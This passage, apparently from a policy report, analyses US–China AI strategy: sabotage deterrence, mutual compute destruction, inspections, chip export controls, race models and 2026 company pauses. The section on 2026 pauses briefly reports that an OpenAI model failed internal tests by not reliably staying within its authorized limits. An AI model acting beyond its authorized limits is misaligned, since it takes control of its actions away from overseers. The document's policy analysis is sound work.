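Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgments, but they suggest that someone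 can take MAIM seriously and still not expect it to work by default.

### Making restraint worthwhile

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI development as by having a rival sabotage it, since either way it no longer has a program. The state might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

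The objection is strong if restraint means giving up AI, and much weaker if a state can keep everything except the most dangerous research. Suppose that a state would end up with 100 in total if it raced and succeeded, and with nothing if its rival sabotaged it, while its ordinary AI industry alone is worth 20. If it can keep the industry by holding back, racing stops being attractive once the chance of sabotage succeeding exceeds 80 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that a rival would attack the ordinary industry by mistake, restraint is worth only 10, and the threshold rises to 90 percent. A state that had to give up the industry too would race unless sabotage was certain to succeed. (The example leaves out the danger of war or of losing control of the AI, both of which are reasons not to race.)

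Transparency helps deterrence most by letting a state show its rival that it is holding back, since it has little reason to do so if the rival can't tell. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim threats at especially risky methods such as recursion to give states a reason to choose safer ones, but this works only if rivals can tell the methods apart.

Two of the RAND researchers who raised the objection have also helped develop alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, which they expect to deter conflict without disrupting technological progress. A rival gains less from attacking an industry that can recover quickly.

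MAIM requires close to the opposite, since frontier projects have to remain vulnerable. Which approach is safer depends partly on how much a lead in AI is worth. If a rival could catch up before the leader gained a decisive advantage, resilient data centers would remove a reason for war. But if the leader could dominate everyone else, resilience would leave the rival with less time to act and fewer options short of a missile strike.

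### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario would make mutual vulnerability part of a formal agreement. Under this arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, either the United States or China could disable the other's data centers, but it would lose its own by doing so.

This would solve two of MAIM's problems, at least for declared chips. Neither country would have to wonder whether a cyberattack would succeed, because both would have agreed in advance to a method that worked. A country also couldn't slow its rival through sabotage and then win the race with its own data centers intact. But hidden chips would survive, so the country with more of them would have an advantage.

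The United States would also lose more than China, about seven H100-equivalents for every one China lost, based on where AI compute has ended up since 2022. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that drew a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that a country whose economy depended less on chips might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, or even carry it out. American leaders could refuse the arrangement for that reason, and Chinese leaders could refuse it because they feared an erratic American president. But the United States is more likely to believe a Chinese threat because China would lose less, and China is the country that currently needs a way to restrain the country in the lead.

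The critique also points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but a dangerous AI takeoff might be visible only to experts who disagree. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese advance that lets AI systems keep learning after release. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The plan has no agreed procedure for settling such a dispute before someone destroys the data centers.

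In reply, one of the scenario's authors wrote that the group would welcome a better procedure, but that even without one, research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation. That is plausible for a dispute both presidents want to settle. In other disputes, the countries could reduce the danger by making the threat gradual, so that a government could disable one data center and lose one of its own before risking the rest.

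### Reassurance or targets

A rival could use a list of data centers to choose targets, though for the largest sites it would reveal little that satellites haven't already shown. Remote sites can be attacked with fewer deaths, which also makes attacking them more tempting. Inspectors who go inside could learn more useful details, such as how the power and cooling work or which software guards the network. AI Frontiers raises the concern that they could also steal research and use it to speed up their own country's project.

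A country can reassure a rival by showing what its chips are being used for. In the spiral described in AI Frontiers, each country expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. An inspection that showed the chips were only serving ordinary customers could stop that spiral. But an inspection that found recursive self-improvement under way could start a war sooner, so transparency is reassuring only when both countries are holding back.

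That gives a country planning a bid a strong reason to refuse inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries to begin with ordinary spying and move towards formal verification once both prefer it to an uncontrolled race. Spying can resolve this problem if it reveals enough to make the first threats believable, which is easier while AI companies' security is poor. Countries that want inspections would do better to negotiate them before security improves, and to start with checks that sample what the chips compute without revealing how to disable the site.

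## Do export controls on AI chips raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

Inspections of data centers remain a proposal, but the United States has restricted exports to China of AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the rules, said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage." Preventing an AI catastrophe was not the stated aim, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether the controls raise or lower that risk.

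### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers couldn't get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. The update also stopped Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023).

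In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a worldwide license requirement for AI chips. Eighteen allies could still buy freely, but most other countries would face caps, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that the administration wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, and to tie everyone else to American AI before China could supply enough chips of its own. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says this left an 18-month gap in which data centers multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

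In August 2025, the new administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). In December, it allowed sales of Nvidia's much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a January 2026 rule moved such exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

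From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the approvals covered almost as much compute as the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

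Few of these chips seem to have reached their buyers. None had by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had started but were very few. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, according to The Indian Express. If they cost $30,000 each on average, that is 80,000 chips, under a tenth of the number approved. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators had not approved large imports. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, so either that count is too high or most of the chips are not in the quarter's sales.

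Export license approvals usually overstate actual trade. In 2021, the Commerce Department said companies used only about half their licenses, according to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021). On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even licensed chips to China. It gave no reason, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid allegations about his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diverting chips.

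### The November rule and the chips that get away

The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a rule aimed at smuggling and rented compute. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Southeast Asian countries had ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies.

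The part on renting applies everywhere outside the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center needs a license for its chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the cap is around 750 H100s. At a third of peak speed, that many H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the cap.

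Chinese companies have ways around the BIS rule on remote access to AI chips. They could rent chips inside the United States, where the rule doesn't apply, a gap that ChinaTalk calls the Northern Virginia problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), commercial recommendation systems are exempt, and existing operators have 90 days to get a license. A company could also use several data centers that are each below the cap, since BIS adds up their compute only if they share resources or workloads.

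Smuggling is a separate problem. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Researchers have since found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may legally import. But a Chinese company could have lawfully rented Blackwell chips abroad before the November rule, so the patterns don't prove smuggling.

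Tracking the chips would help to tell the two apart. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but its use is optional, and smugglers would decline it. The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory and require companies to report diverted chips. Nvidia opposes such requirements. According to Reuters, Congress may add the bill to the annual defense act that it expects to pass in December. Location checks would not address rented compute, because renting a chip does not move it from the location its owner reports.

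### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Counts based on ownership leave out much of the compute Chinese companies use. They officially owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s, and adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.7 million. If rented compute made up two fifths of all the compute they used, as ChinaTalk estimates, they were using the equivalent of around 2.8 million H100s. These estimates come from different dates, but together they suggest that most of China's AI compute came from smuggling and renting. On that count, the five American hyperscalers owned only about five times as much compute as Chinese companies were using.

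China's best models are 6 to 7 months behind America's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the lag has averaged 7 months since 2023. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow close behind American ones. They do this by training on American models' outputs, using American algorithms, and buying the same training tasks as American developers more cheaply.

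If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's compute should be about 12 months behind, and one with a fifth should be about 7 months behind. The observed lag could therefore mean that China has little compute and gets a lot of help from following American developers, or that it has much more compute than the ownership figures suggest. The difference matters for policy because chip controls can address only leaks of compute. Stopping Chinese developers from learning from American models would require better security and restrictions on access to those models.

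The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of various changes to the controls. The table starts from 2.8 million H100-equivalents and assumes that Chinese companies keep using the same share of them for frontier models.

| Change | Chinese compute afterwards (million H100-equivalents) | Change in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggled chips | 2.1 | 1 month longer |
| No rented compute | 1.7 | 2 months longer |
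| Neither | 1.0 | 4 to 5 months longer |
| Delivery of the 879,000 approved chips | 3.7 | 1 month shorter |
| Delivery of all 3.4 million requested chips | 6.2 | 3 to 4 months shorter |

Large changes in the controls shift China's AI progress by a few months, but the lead over China is only 6 or 7 months, and approving every export request could have halved it. The effect over several years is probably larger than these figures, because developers also use compute for experiments that improve their algorithms.

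Chinese companies behave as though the controls hurt. Hudson Institute reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. After the November rule, Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China," and an index of Chinese technology shares lost 13 percent in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings argument that the controls may also be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to be efficient. Greater efficiency is unlikely to favor China for long, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs can use them on far more chips. But it could still weaken every limit measured in FLOP, because developers could do more with the same amount of compute.

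### A second chip industry

The controls have also changed who makes the AI chips China uses. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the country's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41 percent, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000.

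These numbers make the industry look bigger than it is. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will match the total performance of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If Huawei makes 750,000 chips, each would average 8 to 21 percent of a B300's performance.

Restricting chip exports helps Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while restricting exports of chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make for them. Chinese chipmakers can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip, so they use older machines with extra steps that raise costs and ruin more chips. They still aim to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within two years. Even if they managed that, and Huawei's output of computing power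 rose in proportion, Huawei would produce only 5 to 12 percent as much computing power as the United States does today.

Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Supporters of chip sales want to avoid this by keeping China dependent on American chips. In Fortune (2026), Babic and Wong argue that global reliance on American technology gives the United States leverage, which it gives up when it refuses to sell.

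Beijing's reaction to the H200 offer is strong evidence against this. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidies. The authorities did then hold back large imports. The 2022 controls may well have accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency, but lifting some of them didn't end it. Most of that harm has therefore already happened, and keeping the controls now adds less to it than imposing them did.

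### How controls could lower the risk

If China is further behind, fewer developers have the most dangerous capabilities at any one time. This matters especially because most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained. 80,000 Hours says China is expected to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking skills, within months. Each extra month of lag gives defenders another month to fix the flaws such a model could find, before anyone can download one.

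A larger lead also gives the United States more room to slow down, though a government could equally use it to go faster. ChinaTalk expects the lead to survive if American labs had to either give up some of their compute or hold back new models for testing. If labs kept each model private for six extra months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Without the chip controls, Chinese labs would have more compute to make up for that loss.

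Finally, control over the chip supply could help support an international agreement on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that keeping the controls preserves the option of using them later to reinforce international inspections and to stop a third country from becoming an unregulated haven for compute. If American companies sell millions of chips without conditions, nobody can add conditions to those chips later.

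The Council on Foreign Relations has published a tougher version of the same idea. This version describes China's willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments as low, and recommends combining a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure.

### How they could raise it

Much of the case that export controls raise the risk is about how each country interprets the other's intentions. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, objects to a strategy of accelerating as fast as possible while denying China chips. He accepts that the competition is real, but thinks that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of it could lead to outcomes far worse than the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the race as a risk in itself, and suggests that some of the people who warn about China may be exaggerating deliberately. The controls don't force anyone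 to race, since a government could deny a rival chips and also slow down at home, but American officials have mostly defended them as a way to win the race.

Some Chinese commentators see even calls for caution as a trick. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report that draws on a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua on American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe, but people could reach the same view on their own from Amodei's public statements. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, when Amodei called for pacing in September, he also asked the government to stop selling China advanced chips and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible."

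China has answered with its own controls. Its restrictions on rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, hurt the United States enough that it eased off. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce. On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports, and required companies to begin registering such exports at once (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). If the final version discouraged Chinese companies from releasing powerful open models, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly, which could make the world a little safer.

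A separate Chinese chip supply is a more lasting problem, because it would weaken any future treaty. The AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips relies on records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Those two companies' records don't cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, and the Chinese government would decide what inspectors learned about them. *Silent Saboteurs* reports that Dutch and Japanese companies that service machines in Chinese chip factories can see how the factories use them and how production is going. These companies have resisted American pressure to stop, partly because they would lose that information. If they left, China might make fewer chips, but other countries would know less about how many it made.

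The risk of a war over Taiwan is the hardest to assess. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. When Chinese companies could still buy those chips, a war that wrecked the factories would have set back both China and the United States. The better the controls work, the more of that loss would fall on the United States and its allies, so China has less reason to keep the factories safe. But Chinese leaders also have to consider sanctions, trade and the chance of losing, and nobody outside the leadership knows how much AI chips matter to them by comparison.

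Scher and Thiergart describe a route to war that doesn't depend on Taiwan. In their scenario, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and an American company builds AI that can do nearly all remote work. China, afraid of what comes next, threatens to attack unless development slows. The United States accepts a mostly one-sided deal that lets China check that American AI is advancing slowly. In this scenario, the compute gap leads to a slowdown, but through a confrontation that risks nuclear war.

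### What would settle the question

The November rule is a useful test of whether controls gain time. If it removes most of China's rented compute, the lag should grow by about two months over the following year or so. That increase would be barely detectable, because published estimates of the lag differ by up to a month. An increase of four months or more would suggest that smuggling had also fallen. If the lag didn't change at all, Chinese developers would probably be finding other chips or gaining more from following American labs than from compute, and the case that controls gain time would be much weaker.

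Data on Chinese chip production would help to test the other case. If output kept growing quickly after periods of both loose and tight controls, that would suggest that American sales policy no longer affects it much, and that the United States would gain little transparency by selling chips. If output grew faster only when sales stopped, the concern about a hidden supply would be stronger. The H200 episode points to the first possibility, but it lasted less than a year, and new factories take longer than that to build.

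Trust is harder to measure, but diplomats' behavior gives some indication. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect, and China still promised more cooperation on AI, so at least one round of tightening has not ended the talks. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as calibrated to avoid antagonizing China too much, so harsher controls might get a different reaction.

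On the evidence so far, the controls have probably lowered the risk slightly. They have kept China a few months further behind, and Beijing seems set on building its own chips whatever the United States does now. This conclusion is weak because even a small increase in the chance of a war over Taiwan could outweigh that benefit.

### Trading the controls for a slowdown

In 2025, after DeepSeek's success prompted calls for further chip restrictions, Simon Goldstein and Salib argued that the rational American response was international collaboration, not a race. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), they still favor collaboration but propose using export controls to get it. They argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling," meaning tighter limits on trade, to bring about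 a deal that slows both sides.

An example shows why the threat of tighter controls could help and why it may not be enough. Suppose China values refusing a deal at 50 if it keeps its present access to compute, and at 40 if the United States tightens the controls. If the United States keeps its word, a deal that relaxes the controls is worth 70 to China, and a deal that leaves them in place is worth 45. If the United States breaks its word, China gets 30. The table shows how confident China must be that the United States will keep its word before accepting.

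| Deal offered | No threat | Threat of tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down and the United States relaxes the controls | 50% | 25% |
| Both slow down and the controls stay | Never accepts | 67% |

The scores are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. A threat makes China more willing to accept either deal, and offering relief helps at least as much. Someone who wants pacing but also the largest possible lead is making the offer in the bottom row, which China would accept only if it had a lot of trust in the United States.

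Recent history makes that trust hard to build and the threat less believable. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the United States relaxed its controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue and as part of a wider truce, without obtaining any limit on Chinese AI. Beijing may reasonably expect to win the next concession the same way. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as divided between a transactional approach and robust enforcement, with something in between as the likely outcome. Congress could make the threat more believable by writing stricter controls into law, but that would make it harder for a president to promise relief.

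The United States also can't wait indefinitely, because losing access to American chips will hurt China less as it makes more of its own. China can also respond with a threat to restrict rare earth exports.

The United States can't keep a restriction as a permanent advantage and also offer to lift it in a deal, but it could keep some restrictions and trade away others. Chipmaking machines are a poor concession, because a factory goes on producing chips for years after a deal collapses. Finished chips are a better one, because their value as a share of the world's stock falls quickly. If that stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a shipment equal to 5 percent of it today will equal only about half a percent in two years, so China would have to keep earning new shipments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a similar approach for the H200, in which the United States would limit the numbers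 and use each shipment as leverage.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests matching the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself. Unlike trading chips for good behavior on fixed terms, this would maintain a steady American lead, though not the largest possible one. It would be less provocative than the present controls but would still leave China permanently second, which Salib and Goldstein think Beijing won't accept.

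Rented compute may be the most useful thing to offer China. The United States could cut off access the day China broke the agreement, and inspectors could monitor what ran on the chips until then. Under the November rule, BIS could license data centers to serve Chinese companies above the cap for as long as Beijing kept the agreement. The companies might well want this, since they asked for four times as many H200s as they got approval to buy. The Chinese government would be harder to persuade, because it turned those chips away to reduce its dependence on America.

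## Would a country with a compute lead spend it on safety?

A lead over China reduces the risk from AI only if the United States uses it for that purpose. In theory, a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down as it nears dangerous capabilities, spend the extra months on safety, and still stay ahead, while a country level with its rival would fall behind if it slowed down.

To use a compute lead for safety, a country has to know how far ahead it is, or it will fear that any month of caution could lose the race. Its own companies must not be racing each other so closely that none of them dares to slow down. Somebody needs the authority to order a slowdown. The lead also has to survive theft and copying, since a rival that steals the newest model catches up at once.

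The size of a country's lead limits how much extra time it can give to safety work without falling behind. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 16 months, by which time the leader has made eight months of progress, so the slowdown has gained eight months. A complete halt would gain the same eight months, but the rival would catch up after eight months instead of 16. The gain is somewhat larger if the rival slows down too, as the AI Futures Project expects China to do.

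A country with a compute lead can also use some of its extra compute for safety research. If American developers had five times as much compute as their Chinese rivals and gave 60 percent of it to safety research, they would still have twice their rivals' total compute left for everything else.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended and doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds losing. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success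 as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.6, which is 0.3, so it has no reason to lower its safety that far. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the second team could have won with a level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore takes as much care as its lead allows, and a 40 percent risk of disaster remains. At an enmity of 1, the risk would be 70 percent.

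Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the second-place team is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

The model supports the idea that whoever has a clear lead can be cautious without losing it. But like Carlsmith's case for mutual restraint, it assumes that every team believes the danger is real.

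Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so the team with the highest score is the most likely to win but can still lose. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory very likely. States compete less when they discover that the gap between them is wide, but cut safety drastically when they discover that it is narrow. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer once an advantage of 0.3 would win more than about 86 percent of the time.

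A country can also be ahead without knowing it. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

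The leader's caution may also not be enough if the country behind can cause a disaster by itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by treating overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. If the winner's level has a weight of 70 percent, a winner with a perfect safety level of 1 and a rival at 0.2 still faces a 24 percent risk of disaster. They find that the more the loser's choices matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each state has less to gain from its own precautions.

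In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, while a strong and very hostile one may gamble on it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a simpler race on human participants. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants in a game are a poor stand-in for governments, but the result suggests that keeping China behind could lead it to take more risks with safety, which the argument for a lead usually leaves out.

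### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in the summer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

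OpenAI's summer pause and its decision to shelve a model are weak evidence that it would slow down while everything seemed to be going well. It was evidently willing to give up weeks of progress and a product launch, but the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the model had failed OpenAI's own tests. A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to stop whether or not it is ahead.

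In September, Amodei (2026) proposed something closer to planned restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, which left researchers little to study, but today's models can do both. He wants outside evaluators in every frontier company first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with governments such as China's.

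On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This is the best example so far of a leading company choosing to slow down.

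But the benefit may be tiny. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and has been speeding up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped all research for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

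ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't panic at the delay, but one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence.

### A company's lead and a country's lead

A company has much less time to spend on safety than its country does. Epoch AI found that the top model held its place for a median of about seven weeks, so Anthropic's six-week delay could use up most of a typical lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

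Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the second and eight months ahead of China. If the leader alone stops for six months, it loses its lead and delays a dangerous capability by only two months, because the second company gets there first. If both companies stop for six months, the United States can delay the capability by the full six months and still be two months ahead of China.

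In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is consistent with the theory that a developer can be cautious only when it is ahead. But if leads last about seven weeks, Anthropic will rarely have one large enough to meet that condition.

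OpenAI argues for shared limits on similar grounds. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company says a lab that slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites two other recent models with similar results. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, firms find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide their capabilities.

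Only the government could make all American companies slow down together, and President Trump has refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reply to Amodei's September proposal: "whoever wins AI wins." In the race model, this is an enmity close to 1. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei, so in 2026 the companies were more willing to slow down than the government was. But they can't simply agree among themselves, because Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

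Even a president willing to use the lead for safety would have less time than Amodei asks for. A lead of 6 to 12 months allows at most about a year of safety work, and using all of it would leave the United States level with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to protect the lead with chip controls, better security against theft, and measures against training rival models on American models' outputs. Lifland thinks the safety work requires many years, far more than any plausible American lead, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how hard the safety problem is. If a year of work on current models is nearly enough, a well-protected lead could provide that time.

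Security remains a weak point. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which Amodei considers typical of the industry. It has also set up restricted clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. A thief who took the newest weights would erase most of the lead in capability but not the lead in compute. The United States could then pull ahead again, but only by speeding up.

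### How much compute goes to safety

Public figures on safety's share of company compute are hard to compare. In his September essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he counts informing the public and advocating regulation among those efforts, and gives no figure for compute. The November transfers of 100 staff to safety work are more specific, but we can't infer from them how many chips those staff will get.

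In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the Superalignment team, that OpenAI had never delivered the compute. By then the company had disbanded the team. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the amount would not grow with OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI's compute grew as fast as the world's, the promised 20 percent would have been under 2 percent of its total two years later.

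A government that wanted developers to spend a compute lead on safety would therefore need to set a share of current compute for safety and have someone check that developers meet it. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of this kind.

### Committing a leader in advance

Promising caution is easier before a race is close. In the two-team example above, the average risk is 67 percent when teams know each other's capabilities, but 50 percent when no team knows even its own, because teams can't tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk. Companies and governments might accept rules now that they would reject after learning who was ahead.

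Amodei's proposed waiting period is such a rule, and a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's ban on using recent models for AI research. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days instead of nine months, and could still use the model for safety work during that time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's median estimates suggest that a recurring wait of this kind matters much more than delaying one training run.

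| Waiting period, if applied throughout takeoff | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
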